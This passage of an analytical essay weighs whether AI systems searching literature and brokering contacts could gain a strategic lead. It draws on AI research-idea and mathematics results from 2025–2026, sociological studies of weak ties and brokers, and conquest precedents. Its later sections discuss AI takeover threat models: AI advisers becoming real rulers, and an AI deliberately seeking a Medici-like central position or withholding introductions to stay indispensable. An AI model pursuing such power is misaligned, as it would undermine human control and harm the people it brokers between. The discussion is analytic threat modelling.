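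Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either the experts or the AI system to carry out. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. After the projects, the overall score of the AI ideas fell by about two points and that of the experts' ideas by about 0.6, which left the experts' ideas slightly ahead. With 43 projects, that lead could easily be luck, but the AI ideas lost more on every measure. Some of the AI ideas may have looked new only because people who knew the field would have expected them to fail.

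A 2024 model wrote those ideas, so the scores are out of date. *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a newer system. The system starts from a published paper and builds a team of AI agents, each with the background of one of the paper's authors. The agents search the literature in rounds and criticise each other's proposals. Starting from 144 papers, the system produced more varied and more novel ideas than earlier systems. Their quality fell between that of the papers a leading machine-learning conference accepted in 2025 and those it rejected.

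That would be respectable for a graduate student, but Chen and Zhang judged the ideas only as text. The AI ideas in the 2024 experiment also looked good at first, then looked worse after someone had spent 100 hours working on them.

### An attempt to build the daydreaming loop

The software engineer Sean Goedecke had been trying to build something like Gwern's loop before Gwern described it. In *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, he reports that joining two random ideas worked badly with all five models he tried, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. The models produced vague connections. Given touch screens and underground fungal networks, for example, a model might propose a touch screen that "leverages" the fungus's networked nature, with no indication of what that would be.

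Even finding random ideas to combine was hard. When Goedecke repeatedly asked the model for a concrete fact, he kept getting the same few. He ended up asking for twenty facts about one discipline after another and pasting them into a file. He also tried filling the model's input with scraps of poetry and prose to imitate a wandering mind, but the answers stayed the same.

He improved the results by restricting the ideas to mechanisms, meaning ways something works, and giving the system a specific problem to solve. He chose a problem he knew well, because he had found that he could not tell good ideas from bad ones in unfamiliar fields. The system then produced a few ideas that were new to him and seemed promising. He guessed that he would pay for it if it were 30% better.

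This is one programmer's informal project, with no scores and with models that are now well behind the best. Its result does agree with the citation studies, though, in which the most successful papers added something unusual to familiar material. Starting with a specific problem also makes the hit rate easier to improve, because a system that starts with the chemist's peeling coating has to compare it with a million notes, while one with no starting problem has to search 500 billion pairs of notes.

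### Hypotheses that went to the laboratory

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, describe a test with the microbiologist José Penadés at Imperial College London. His group had spent about a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The pieces pick up tails from different viruses, which let them enter different bacteria. The group had not yet published this answer, and the co-scientist took about two days to rank it first among its hypotheses.

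New Scientist later reported that the facts needed for the answer had already been published, some of them in a 2023 paper by Penadés's own group. So the co-scientist did make a discovery by connecting published facts, as Dwarkesh wanted, but those facts were closely related and came from one specialty. It also helped that the question was chosen by someone who already knew it had an answer. Most of that decade was spent on experiments, which the co-scientist did not have to do.

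In another test, the Stanford geneticist Gary Peltz and his colleagues looked for existing drugs that might reduce liver scarring. They tried drugs for three targets that the co-scientist suggested and for two that Peltz picked. In small clumps of lab-grown liver tissue, two of the co-scientist's three worked and neither of Peltz's did. With so few targets, this could easily be chance. If two of the five were going to work and the picks were equally good, both successes would be among the co-scientist's three 30% of the time.

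The research organisation FutureHouse had its system, Robin, interpret the results as well. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used it to look for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and suggested more drugs. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. It made the cells clear more debris in a dish, but showing that it saves anyone's sight would take several years of trials. Researchers had already studied the same class of drugs in other diseases of the retina, so the connection was useful but not distant.

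A successor called Kosmos can read about 1,500 papers and write 42,000 lines of analysis code in a single run. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had independent scientists check 102 statements from the system's reports, and they judged 79% accurate. Accuracy was 86% for statements about data and 82% for statements about the literature, but only 58% for statements that interpreted different pieces of evidence together. A broad search would mostly produce statements of this last kind. If a conclusion rested on three of them, all three would be right about 20% of the time.

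The best laboratory hit rate of 2026 comes from protein design. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins to attach to a chosen target, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and pick candidates. About 11% of the designs attached to their targets, according to UA.News's summary of a report in Nature. If each design has an independent 11% chance, a laboratory needs to make only 26 for a 95% chance that at least one attaches. Testing that many is practical, whereas the fish-oil program's ranking would have required a thousand trials.

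The model produced the proteins by reasoning about shapes and writing code to explore them, not by noticing an overlooked link between two literatures. This is closer to engineering. Binding is also only the first thing a drug has to do.

### Answers that were already in print

GPT-5 found solutions to ten problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős by searching papers that other people had published. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, objected that "open" on the site only meant that he did not know of a solution.

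The announcement was wrong about the system's mathematical ability, but the result was rather good evidence of what broad search can do. Mathematicians had already solved these problems while others still listed them as open, and the system matched the problems to their solutions by reading obscure papers. Vosgerau's forgotten article on magnesium was a similar case, except that here nobody had to run a trial.

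In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 problems listed as open on Bloom's site of Erdős problems. Mathematicians graded 200 candidate solutions. Of these, 137 were fundamentally wrong, 50 were correct only under a trivial reading of the question, and 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Eight of those 13 problems had already been solved in the literature, and the other five solutions seemed to be new. Novelty is hard to establish, however, because a model can reproduce an argument from its training data without any sign that it has done so.

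Another Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, avoids most of this grading by writing its proofs in a form that a computer can check. It solved nine open Erdős problems, according to *AlphaProof Nexus solves open Erdős problems*, an entry on the link-collecting site backlist. According to a quotation on backlist, it attempted 353, for a few hundred dollars per problem. If each attempt cost $300, each solved problem cost about $12,000.

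### The 2026 wave in mathematics

*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026) quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who called 2025 the year when AI "really started being useful for many different tasks". No single result had a major impact on the field until 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the disproof the first historically significant proof by an AI model.

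Bigger results soon followed from OpenAI: ten in August, a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September, and 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems on 6 October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

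Most AI results are not counterexamples, even though counterexamples are easier to find by trying many possibilities. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, or 21%.

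The systems still failed far more often than they succeeded. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems without success (Zvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). In October, the model solved under 10% of the problems it received, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (*Open No More*, 2026). The table compares the results that have published figures for both attempts and successes.

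| System and problems | Attempted | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Gemini system, Erdős problems | 700 | 13, of which 5 seemed new | 1.9% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| DeepMind agent, conjectures about number sequences | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| OpenAI's model, major open problems (October 2026) | about 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% |

OpenAI's figure includes partial solutions. Leech and colleagues report that the company counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions would be about 6% of the problems attempted. An earlier announcement gave a success rate of 45%, so the rate must depend heavily on which problems people choose.

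The search was also cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each solved problem cost between about $1,000 and $11,000. Less than a year earlier, Generous and colleagues had guessed that human mathematicians would need about a million dollars to produce one promising idea, perhaps a hundred times what the AI system's finished proofs cost.

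In these cases, people had already picked out the valuable questions, often decades earlier, and the model only had to answer them. The percentages therefore don't measure the hit rate of broad search, which may be one in a million or far lower. Nicholas Williams, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), points out that mathematicians also have to work out which conjectures are good. AI systems can do some of this, and Quanta describes cases in which they both formulated and proved a conjecture. But no one has counted how many machine-made conjectures people turned out to care about.

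### Connecting distant work or building something new

Roman Sauer, who also wrote to Proofs and Prompts, gives the best evidence that models connect distant work. His favourite trick for studying certain geometric spaces is to replace them with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. He used it in a paper with Sabine Braun about curvature, and Hannah Alpert extended their work in a second paper. OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335 on its list both draw on the trick and on both papers, although in Sauer's view the problems "could not be farther apart". Sauer had not applied the trick to either problem, though he knew it better than anyone.

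The unit distance result is of the same kind. Quanta reports that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and that mathematicians improved the result substantially within weeks. Once the model had made the connection, specialists could take it further.

In other cases the methods were known and the hard part was combining them. One of the October papers shows that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a strip that nobody had been able to rule out. Leech and colleagues are unsure whether the proof contains much original work, and the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. But the argument takes 199 pages, and OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably needed much more than three hours of computing. A system that only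 suggested combining the two methods would have left nearly all of the work undone.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems to depend much less on connections. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than standard methods do. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, has worked towards a proof for many years. In messages her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she says the proof introduces a completely new code, with "some crazy recursive construction", and uses neither of the codes she would have expected. She also found many of its citations irrelevant. The model had presumably read all the earlier work, but the main idea did not come from it.

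The elliptic curve records are at the other extreme. An elliptic curve is a kind of equation, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. According to Quanta's November 2026 article *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The previous step, from 28 to 29, had taken 18 years. The new searches were more extensive and cleverer, but they used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 and looked where people already knew to look, so nobody had to find a connection or invent a construction.

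William Gasarch, who shares a blog with Fortnow, joked that AI is "merely combining known ideas", whereas mathematicians come up with new ones (Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*). The joke is a fair warning against making too much of this distinction, since any proof can be broken down into known steps. But the distinction still matters for whether a company could gain a lead, because rivals can read the same published mathematics. To get ahead, the company would need a model that reasons for longer or invents better constructions, and that would be a lead in AI rather than in broad search.

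Some results also helped produce others, as Gwern had hoped the contents of his store would. The October release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain common type, whether it has a solution in fractions, and this proof depends on two other new results in the release. Four other papers in the release cite the result about the zeta function. The model, or the people running it, had begun to build on discoveries that no outsider had yet seen, as a leader who hoarded discoveries would.

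### How long the leaders stayed ahead

In October 2026 two companies made the same discovery at almost the same time. It concerned 3-SAT, a logic problem in which one has a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, and must decide whether any set of answers satisfies them all. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, held that every method of solving it needs a time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The hypothesis was false, and the news came out as follows:

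- **16 October.** An internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm using 14 million tokens (fragments of words) of output and no human input, according to Anthropic (2026), in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.
- **26 October.** OpenAI announced its own refutation in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.
- **27 October.** Anthropic posted its paper, which describes the two results as independent and concurrent.
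- **28 October.** Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had by now posted simpler proofs, as Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).
- **28 November.** A simpler refutation still was available, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

If Anthropic had kept the algorithm secret, it would have had it to itself for ten days at most. It may never have been ahead, since it is not public when OpenAI's model found its version. Ten days is a very short lead for a discovery that everyone had missed since 1999. At the conversion rate above, 14 million tokens cost less than $1,000, so any company with a comparable model could have afforded the successful attempt and many failed ones.

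Navier–Stokes was another near-tie. Hours before OpenAI announced its solution, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted his and Alpöge's progress on the problem, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). This case is harder to interpret because Buckmaster had been in contact with OpenAI, and he and Alpöge were following a programme that two other mathematicians had started.

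Ties like these are to be expected when rivals with similar models try the same famous problems. They are weaker evidence about obscure problems, because nobody keeps a list of problems like the chemist's coating, so two companies are much less likely to work on one in the same month. The public record is also biased, because it can leave out long leads. If a company made a discovery in 2025 and has told nobody, and no rival has found it, outsiders can't see that lead.

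Publication helped people catch up even faster. O'Donnell and Kintali needed two days once they knew that the hypothesis was false and could read one proof. A leader who wanted to preserve an advantage would have to hide a discovery's existence as well as its details, because rivals who know that something is possible know where to spend their effort.

Holding this discovery would not have brought much power in any case. The theorem is very important, but it is useless for breaking codes. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the OpenAI paper's own settings that its algorithm starts to do better than trying every possibility only when the input has 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number about 39,000 digits long. No computer could store such a problem. According to Computational Complexity, the algorithm also gives nothing new for other well-known hard problems,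 such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

### Why mathematics may mislead

Results are unusually easy to check in mathematics. Many of the 2026 proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of OpenAI's October results had a complete Lean version. Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Alpöge's four-page announcement of the Riemann hypothesis came with 17 million lines of Lean. No person will ever read all of that code, and checking it doesn't require anyone to. When Alpöge announced a result on another famous problem, the Jacobian conjecture, people had verified it by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026).

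A checker like that filters out the false connections that would otherwise outnumber the true ones. Lean approves practically no false proofs, so a searcher can make millions of attempts and keep only what passes. Developers can also use checkable problems to train the model, because a computer can mark the answers. Both advantages are smaller in fields where the only way to test an idea is to try it in practice.

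Errors in mathematics show up quickly, even without a full Lean version. Within four days of the October release, OpenAI had withdrawn 3 of its proofs and repaired 14 others. The fish-oil trial took six weeks to test a single connection and still left some doubt. The difference grows when discoveries build on each other. The proof about solutions in fractions, for example, rested on two results that the same model had produced days before. If each of those steps had needed a six-week trial, the chain would have taken at least three months, and an error in an early step could have wasted the later work.

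A model working on a mathematical problem can also find everything it needs in the problem statement and published papers, or work it out. The boat-builder's trick and most of the small facts that decide whether a coating sticks or a cell culture survives were never written up. A system cannot deduce them by reasoning better, but it might collect them by talking with enough people.

A discovery may also have no immediate practical use. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he knows of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a calculation central to signal processing, but by so little that he does not expect anyone to use it soon. He does think practical value would follow once people understood the new ideas, or let AI models understand and apply them. People may be slow to understand them, however. Moshkovitz called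 the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, and OpenAI describes its October manuscripts on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and two other subjects as "raw research data".

The results in mathematics are probably a good guide to the parts of a strategic contest that happen inside a computer, such as hacking and code-breaking. Robin and the protein designs are a better guide to submarine detection, missile defence and new drugs. In those fields, an AI system can raise the share of ideas that work to perhaps one in ten, but somebody still has to build and test them.

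## What studies of human networks show

People look for unwritten knowledge, like the boat-builder's trick, through their contacts. Sociologists have measured how much it helps to have contacts in many different circles, and their results give a baseline for an AI system that could have millions of contacts.

### Acquaintances and close friends

In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that acquaintances, or weak ties, are especially useful for finding a job. A person's close friends are likely to meet through that person, so they tend to know each other and hear the same news. Acquaintances are more likely to have heard something new because, as MIT News explains, they move in circles that overlap less with the person's own.

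Granovetter surveyed people in a Boston suburb who had found work through a contact. He asked how often they saw that contact at the time. About 17% said at least twice a week, 56% said less often but more than once a year, and 28% said once a year or less.

These answers don't show that an acquaintance is more useful than a friend, because most people have far more acquaintances than friends. If each job-seeker had 10 close friends and 200 acquaintances, each friend would have been about four times as likely as each acquaintance to supply the lead. According to MIT Sloan, later studies of much larger networks found a similar pattern, which researchers called the "paradox of weak ties". But friends tend to have similar skills and interests, so two friends may end up at the same company without either helping the other.

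### The LinkedIn experiments

Separating the two explanations would take an experiment that assigns people new acquaintances at random. LinkedIn more or less ran one through its "People You May Know" feature, which suggests new contacts. Between 2015 and 2019, the company tested different versions of the feature on randomly chosen users. Some versions led people to add more weak ties, and others more strong ones.

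Karthik Rajkumar of LinkedIn and four co-authors analysed the results in 2022. The 2015 tests involved over 4 million users and the 2019 tests over 16 million. In the 2019 tests, users made about 2 billion new connections and sent over 70 million job applications, which led to 600,000 new jobs. The researchers counted a tie as having led to a job if someone joined a contact's company at least a year after the contact started there and at least a year after the two connected.

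Strong ties again looked better in the raw data, but the result reversed when the researchers used only the differences caused by the random assignment. New contacts were most likely to lead to a job if they shared about ten mutual connections with the user. When the researchers measured strength by how often two people exchanged messages, the weakest ties did best. Weak ties led to more job applications in industries that use a lot of software, while strong ties led to more in less digital industries.

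The most useful new contacts were people at a moderate distance, and complete strangers were less useful. This resembles the finding that the most cited papers add a few unusual sources to mostly familiar ones. A system that introduced people with nothing in common might do worse than one that introduced people one or two social circles apart.

Even the best kind of new tie led to a job well under 1% of the time. That is a good result for one click, but it means that people who search through acquaintances also have a low hit rate.

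The experiments also show how much influence the owner of a network can have. By adjusting one feature, LinkedIn changed who millions of people knew and, to some extent, where they worked. LinkedIn is probably the closest anyone has come to an AI that introduces people to each other on a large scale. This hasn't made the company powerful outside its own market, but it was trying to improve a product rather than gain power, and users were free to ignore its suggestions.

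### Brokers and their ideas

The sociologist Ronald Burt studied what brokers, people who link separate groups, gain by doing so. In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004), he examined 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company. He gave each manager a score for "network constraint", which is close to 100 if the manager's contacts all talk to each other and low if they don't, as is the case for a broker.

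Burt then asked the managers for the one change that would most improve the supply chain. Two senior executives rated the 455 ideas he received from 1 to 5, without seeing names. The table compares managers at the two ends of the range. Its first row gives a statistical model's estimates for scores of 10 and 100, and the other rows give averages for roughly the lowest-scoring third of managers and the highest-scoring third.

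| | Contacts mostly separate | Contacts closely connected |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a promotion or above-average raise | 68% | 28% |
| Average rating of the manager's idea | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Share of ideas that both judges dismissed | 14% | 43% |

Brokers were also more likely to receive outstanding evaluations two years in a row. Among directors and vice presidents, a score ten points lower was associated with about $6,900 more in salary, after Burt controlled for rank, age, education and location. In the two lowest ranks, the score had no clear association with salary.

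Burt explains why brokers have better ideas by describing creativity as "an import-export business". An idea that is ordinary in one group can be valuable in another, so a broker can seem creative just by carrying it across. In the simplest case, the broker tells each group about the other's problems. A broker can also transfer a method, as the AI does with the boat-builder's trick. Or the broker can see an analogy between groups that seem to have nothing in common, or combine their ideas into something new.

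The results are correlations, so they may partly reflect who becomes a broker. A manager known for good ideas will probably get more invitations to talk to other departments. The judges may also have preferred ideas close to their own concerns, since both ran large units and had to think about the whole company. Burt doubts this, because higher-ranking managers did not get better ratings once he controlled for their networks. The judges also rated the ideas only as text, which was a poor guide in the earlier tests of research ideas.

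Very few managers did anything with their ideas. About 31% had never discussed theirs with anyone, and those who had usually chose a close colleague. Ten months later, Burt gave the new head of the supply chain a list of the 100 top ideas, chosen for their ratings or because senior people had proposed them. The head knew of only 16 managers on the list who had tried to win support for their idea. An AI could easily bring a good idea to the department that needs it, but somebody there would still have to argue for it, find the money and put up with objections.

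### Searching for a stranger

In the 1960s, the psychologists Jeffrey Travers and Stanley Milgram asked people to get a letter to a stranger by passing it from one acquaintance to the next. Dodds, Muhamad and Watts repeated the experiment by e-mail in *An experimental study of search in global social networks* (2003). More than 60,000 people each tried to reach one of 18 targets in 13 countries, such as an Australian police officer or a potter in New Zealand, by writing to someone they knew who might be closer to the target. Each recipient then had two weeks to forward the message in the same way.

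The participants started 24,163 chains, according to CBS News, and 384 of them (1.6%) reached their targets. The completed chains took about four steps on average, but long chains are more likely to break before they finish. Dodds and colleagues corrected for this and estimated that a typical search would take five to seven steps if nobody dropped out. Goel, Muhamad and Watts (2009) later analysed 162,328 chains and found that about half could finish in six or seven steps. They estimated a much longer average, so some people are hard to reach.

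Most chains failed because people stopped passing them on. Watts told CBS News that interest had faded, and Science News Explores' *It’s a Small E-mail World After All* adds that many people were too busy. After the first step, about 37% of people forwarded the message, compared with about 75% in the 1960s. Some e-mails also ended up in spam filters or looked like spam to recipients.

It is hard to fully separate the effects of motivation and path length on whether a chain reaches its target. A professor in Ithaca, New York, received 168 of the 384 completed chains, while an unemployed man in Indonesia and a student in Croatia received none. Most participants were North American and had been to college, so the professor was probably closer to them in the network. But people were also less likely to give up on a chain to the professor (54% gave up at each step, compared with 63% overall),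 perhaps because they expected it to succeed.

The successful chains relied more on acquaintances. People described 47% of the links in them as casual or not close, compared with 25% in the chains that failed. People in successful chains also more often chose the next person because their job was similar to the target's (37% against 8%). Choosing someone because they had many friends rarely worked.

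An AI that already talks with both the chemist and the boat-builder can ask the boat-builder for help directly, without going through a chain. How much this improves the odds depends on how the boat-builder treats the request. When Dodds and colleagues first tried to recruit people by writing to a purchased list of e-mail addresses, fewer than 0.5% responded. The table uses their figures to compare the possibilities.

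| How the request arrives | Chance that each person helps | Chance that it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Six people in a row forward an e-mail | 37% | 0.26% |
| Six people in a row forward a letter, as in the 1960s | 75% | 18% |
| An AI asks, and gets the response a friend would get | 37% | 37% |
| An AI asks, and gets the response a mass e-mail would get | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The AI succeeds over 100 times as often as the e-mail chain if people respond to it as they would to a friend, but only about twice as often if they treat it as junk mail. Knowing exactly whom to ask therefore helps the AI little if people ignore it.

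### Ten balloons in nine hours

Money can solve part of the motivation problem. On 5 December 2009 the American defence research agency DARPA put up ten red weather balloons at undisclosed places across the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A team from MIT won in under nine hours, although it had only a few days to recruit helpers.

The team promised $2,000 to the first person to report each balloon. Whoever had recruited that person would get $1,000, the recruiter's own recruiter $500, and so on, with each payment half the one before. The payments for one balloon could never exceed $4,000, however long the chain, so the prize was certain to cover them. People could earn money by telling their friends, even if they lived nowhere near a balloon, whereas with an ordinary reward they would have been creating competitors for themselves.

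The contest was easier than the e-mail study in one respect, because any passer-by could report a balloon and nobody had to reach a particular person. Teams could also get help without paying for it. A team from Georgia Tech promised to give its winnings to the Red Cross and found nine of the ten balloons.

An AI with a budget could make the same kind of offer to millions of people at once. But the teams also received false sightings, some of them deliberate fakes, and had to separate them from the real ones. Two people in different places can confirm a balloon by looking up, but a paid tip about an unpublished laboratory method or a rival's plans would be much harder to check, and a reward gives people a reason to invent one.

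### The Medici

Brokers can gain political power as well as better pay. Burt's 1992 book *Structural Holes* uses the Latin phrase *tertius gaudens*, "the third who rejoices", for someone who profits by standing between people in conflict. One example in his later article is Cosimo de' Medici, who took control of Florence in 1434 and had contacts with opposing family factions.

In a 1993 study of the city's marriages, loans and business partnerships, John Padgett and Christopher Ansell worked out how this happened. The families that supported the Medici had few ties to each other and dealt with one another mainly through the Medici. The opposing families had intermarried so much that many of them had influence and nobody was clearly in charge. When the two sides confronted each other, the Medici could get their supporters to turn out together, but the opposition could not.

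The Medici also owned one of the richest banks in Europe, so their position in the network was only part of their advantage. The city they gained control of had about 40,000 people. Padgett and Ansell doubt that Cosimo planned the network. They think he realised what it could do only shortly before he used it. An AI with records of who trusts, owes and dislikes whom could look for such a position on purpose, so the case is more worrying than the size of Florence suggests.

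### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo, who compared AI companies to the conquistadors in the argument about states, describes their conquests in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He wanted to show that a small group can conquer a much larger one without overwhelming technology. His three cases began within about 25 years of each other.

- **Hernán Cortés** landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He allied with peoples who resented Aztec rule, took the emperor hostage in his own palace, and defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. About 1,000 Spaniards took part in the final assault on the capital in 1521, alongside 80,000 to 200,000 local allies.
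- **Francisco Pizarro** reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war. He promised to come in peace, seized the emperor at their first meeting, and gave orders through him and later through other puppet rulers.
- **Afonso de Albuquerque** set out to control trade in the Indian Ocean by capturing its main ports for Portugal. By 1513 he had largely done so, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. In several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did, but he too found allies in local conflicts.

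Only about 1% of the army that took the Aztec capital was Spanish, so Cortés won largely by getting other people to fight for him. Kokotajlo thinks better weapons mattered but would not have been enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he landed, but he quickly learned which groups he could turn against each other. Pizarro presumably copied Cortés's tactic of taking hostages, and the Inca emperor had no such example to warn him.

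This last point concerns brokerage as much as cunning, because the Spanish had contact with both empires and could carry lessons from one to the other. An AI that watched thousands of negotiations and power struggles would have a similar advantage over people who had each seen only a few. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

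Matthew Barnett objected in the comments that disease explains the American conquests better. He cited estimates that smallpox killed 60% to 90% of the Inca population within a few years. Smallpox had killed the previous emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off the civil war. Barnett pointed out that African states were no better armed than the Aztecs and Incas, but Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late 19th century because Africans were immune to the same diseases.

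Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso, and that smallpox reached the Aztecs after Cortés had taken their emperor hostage and made his most important alliance. He argued that even a 90% loss of strength would have left the empires vastly stronger on paper than the invaders. If the original lesson was that a force can take over a region 10,000 times its size, the corrected lesson would be that it can take over a region 1,000 times its size. Barnett answered that a state that loses most of its people, including its commanders, loses much more than 90% of its power. Kokotajlo added a caveat about "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed.

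Barnett's reply about Afonso is good, but it supports his conclusion less than it seems to. Afonso captured ports and did not try to rule the empires behind them. A small force took over a whole empire only in the two cases where an epidemic struck. A searcher who found a way to cause an epidemic would have a major strategic advantage without any allies, so Barnett's explanation is hardly more comforting.

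Another problem is the choice of cases, because Kokotajlo was looking for a success when he found Afonso. Anyone estimating the odds for a small force would also have to count failures like that of Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the Spanish force that failed to arrest Cortés. Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico. Kokotajlo denies that he picked only winners, arguing that three great conquests from the same small region within a few decades can hardly be a coincidence. Before he found Afonso, he also predicted that a third case would exist.

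Much of the evidence also comes from the winners. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that Spanish accounts present the conquest as a just war and treat the native people as childlike, so they probably exaggerate how easily the Spanish outwitted everyone. Cortés's allies had their own reasons to fight and may have thought they were using him, but the Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too. In Peru, the Spanish did not gain complete control until 1572, 40 years after Pizarro arrived.

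### Why brokers lose their advantage

Most brokers' gains don't last. Two people with many friends in common keep running into each other, but a link between people in separate groups lasts only if they work to maintain it. In a four-year study of investment bankers, Burt found that about nine in ten such links had disappeared a year later.

A broker's advantage can also disappear when others try to become brokers too. Vincent Buskens and Arnout van de Rijt (2008) modelled a network in which everyone adds and drops contacts in order to stand between people who don't know each other. The network usually settles into two groups of about equal size, where each person knows everybody in the other group and nobody in their own. Nobody then has an advantage, because each person links the same people as every other member of their group.

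Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005), in *Structural holes in social networks*, get the opposite result from different assumptions. In their model, any two people who can deal with each other create one unit of value. If they are directly linked, each gets half. If they can reach each other only through one other person, all three get a third. A link costs each of the two people it joins an amount *c*. When the population is large and *c* is between 1/6 and 1/2, the only stable network is a star, in which everyone else is linked only to one person at the centre.

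With *n* people, the person at the centre earns (*n* − 1)/2 + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − (*n* − 1)*c*, and everyone else earns 1/2 + (*n* − 2)/3 − *c*. For 1,000 people and a cost *c* of 0.4, the centre earns about 166,000 and each of the others earns about 333. The centre therefore earns about 500 times as much, even though everyone started out the same, and this ratio grows with the population.

No person could maintain links with a whole population. When Goyal and Vega-Redondo limit each person's links, they expect several local centres to form, each with its own followers. An AI has no such limit, or a very high one, so it could come much closer to the original star network than any human broker.

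But the centre earns this much only while it is the only route between people. In the model, a go-between gets nothing from two people who have another route to each other. If everyone talked to two AI systems, neither would earn anything from introductions. Two people can also bypass the centre by linking directly, which raises each one's share from a third to a half. They will do so whenever a link costs each of them less than the 1/6 they gain. An AI that introduces the chemist to the boat-builder makes their link very easy to form, and they may not need the AI the next time. To stay at the centre, it would have to pass on answers without letting people meet.

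Even that might not work for ideas. In the model, people divide a fixed amount of value, as in a trade, but the chemist can pass the trick on to others for nothing. The model is therefore a better fit for an AI that arranges deals than for one that spreads knowledge.

### The limits that remain

An AI would not have the limits of memory and time that make human brokers rare. People with contacts in many circles usually have little time for each, which is why the ties that bring new information tend to be weak. An AI could talk to a chemist every day and still bring news from an unrelated field such as boatbuilding. It could remember a remark from three years ago, so its side of a relationship would not fade. It could also take an idea to every department that might use it, whereas most of the managers Burt studied told only a close colleague, if anyone.

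An AI could not give other people more time. If it found 1,000 promising matches a year for the chemist, and the chemist could follow up one a week, about 95% would go unused. The value of the search would depend on how well the AI ranked the matches, and its suggestions would compete for the chemist's attention with those from every other system and person. Money would help, as it did with the balloons, but a busy expert's time may cost far more than $2,000.

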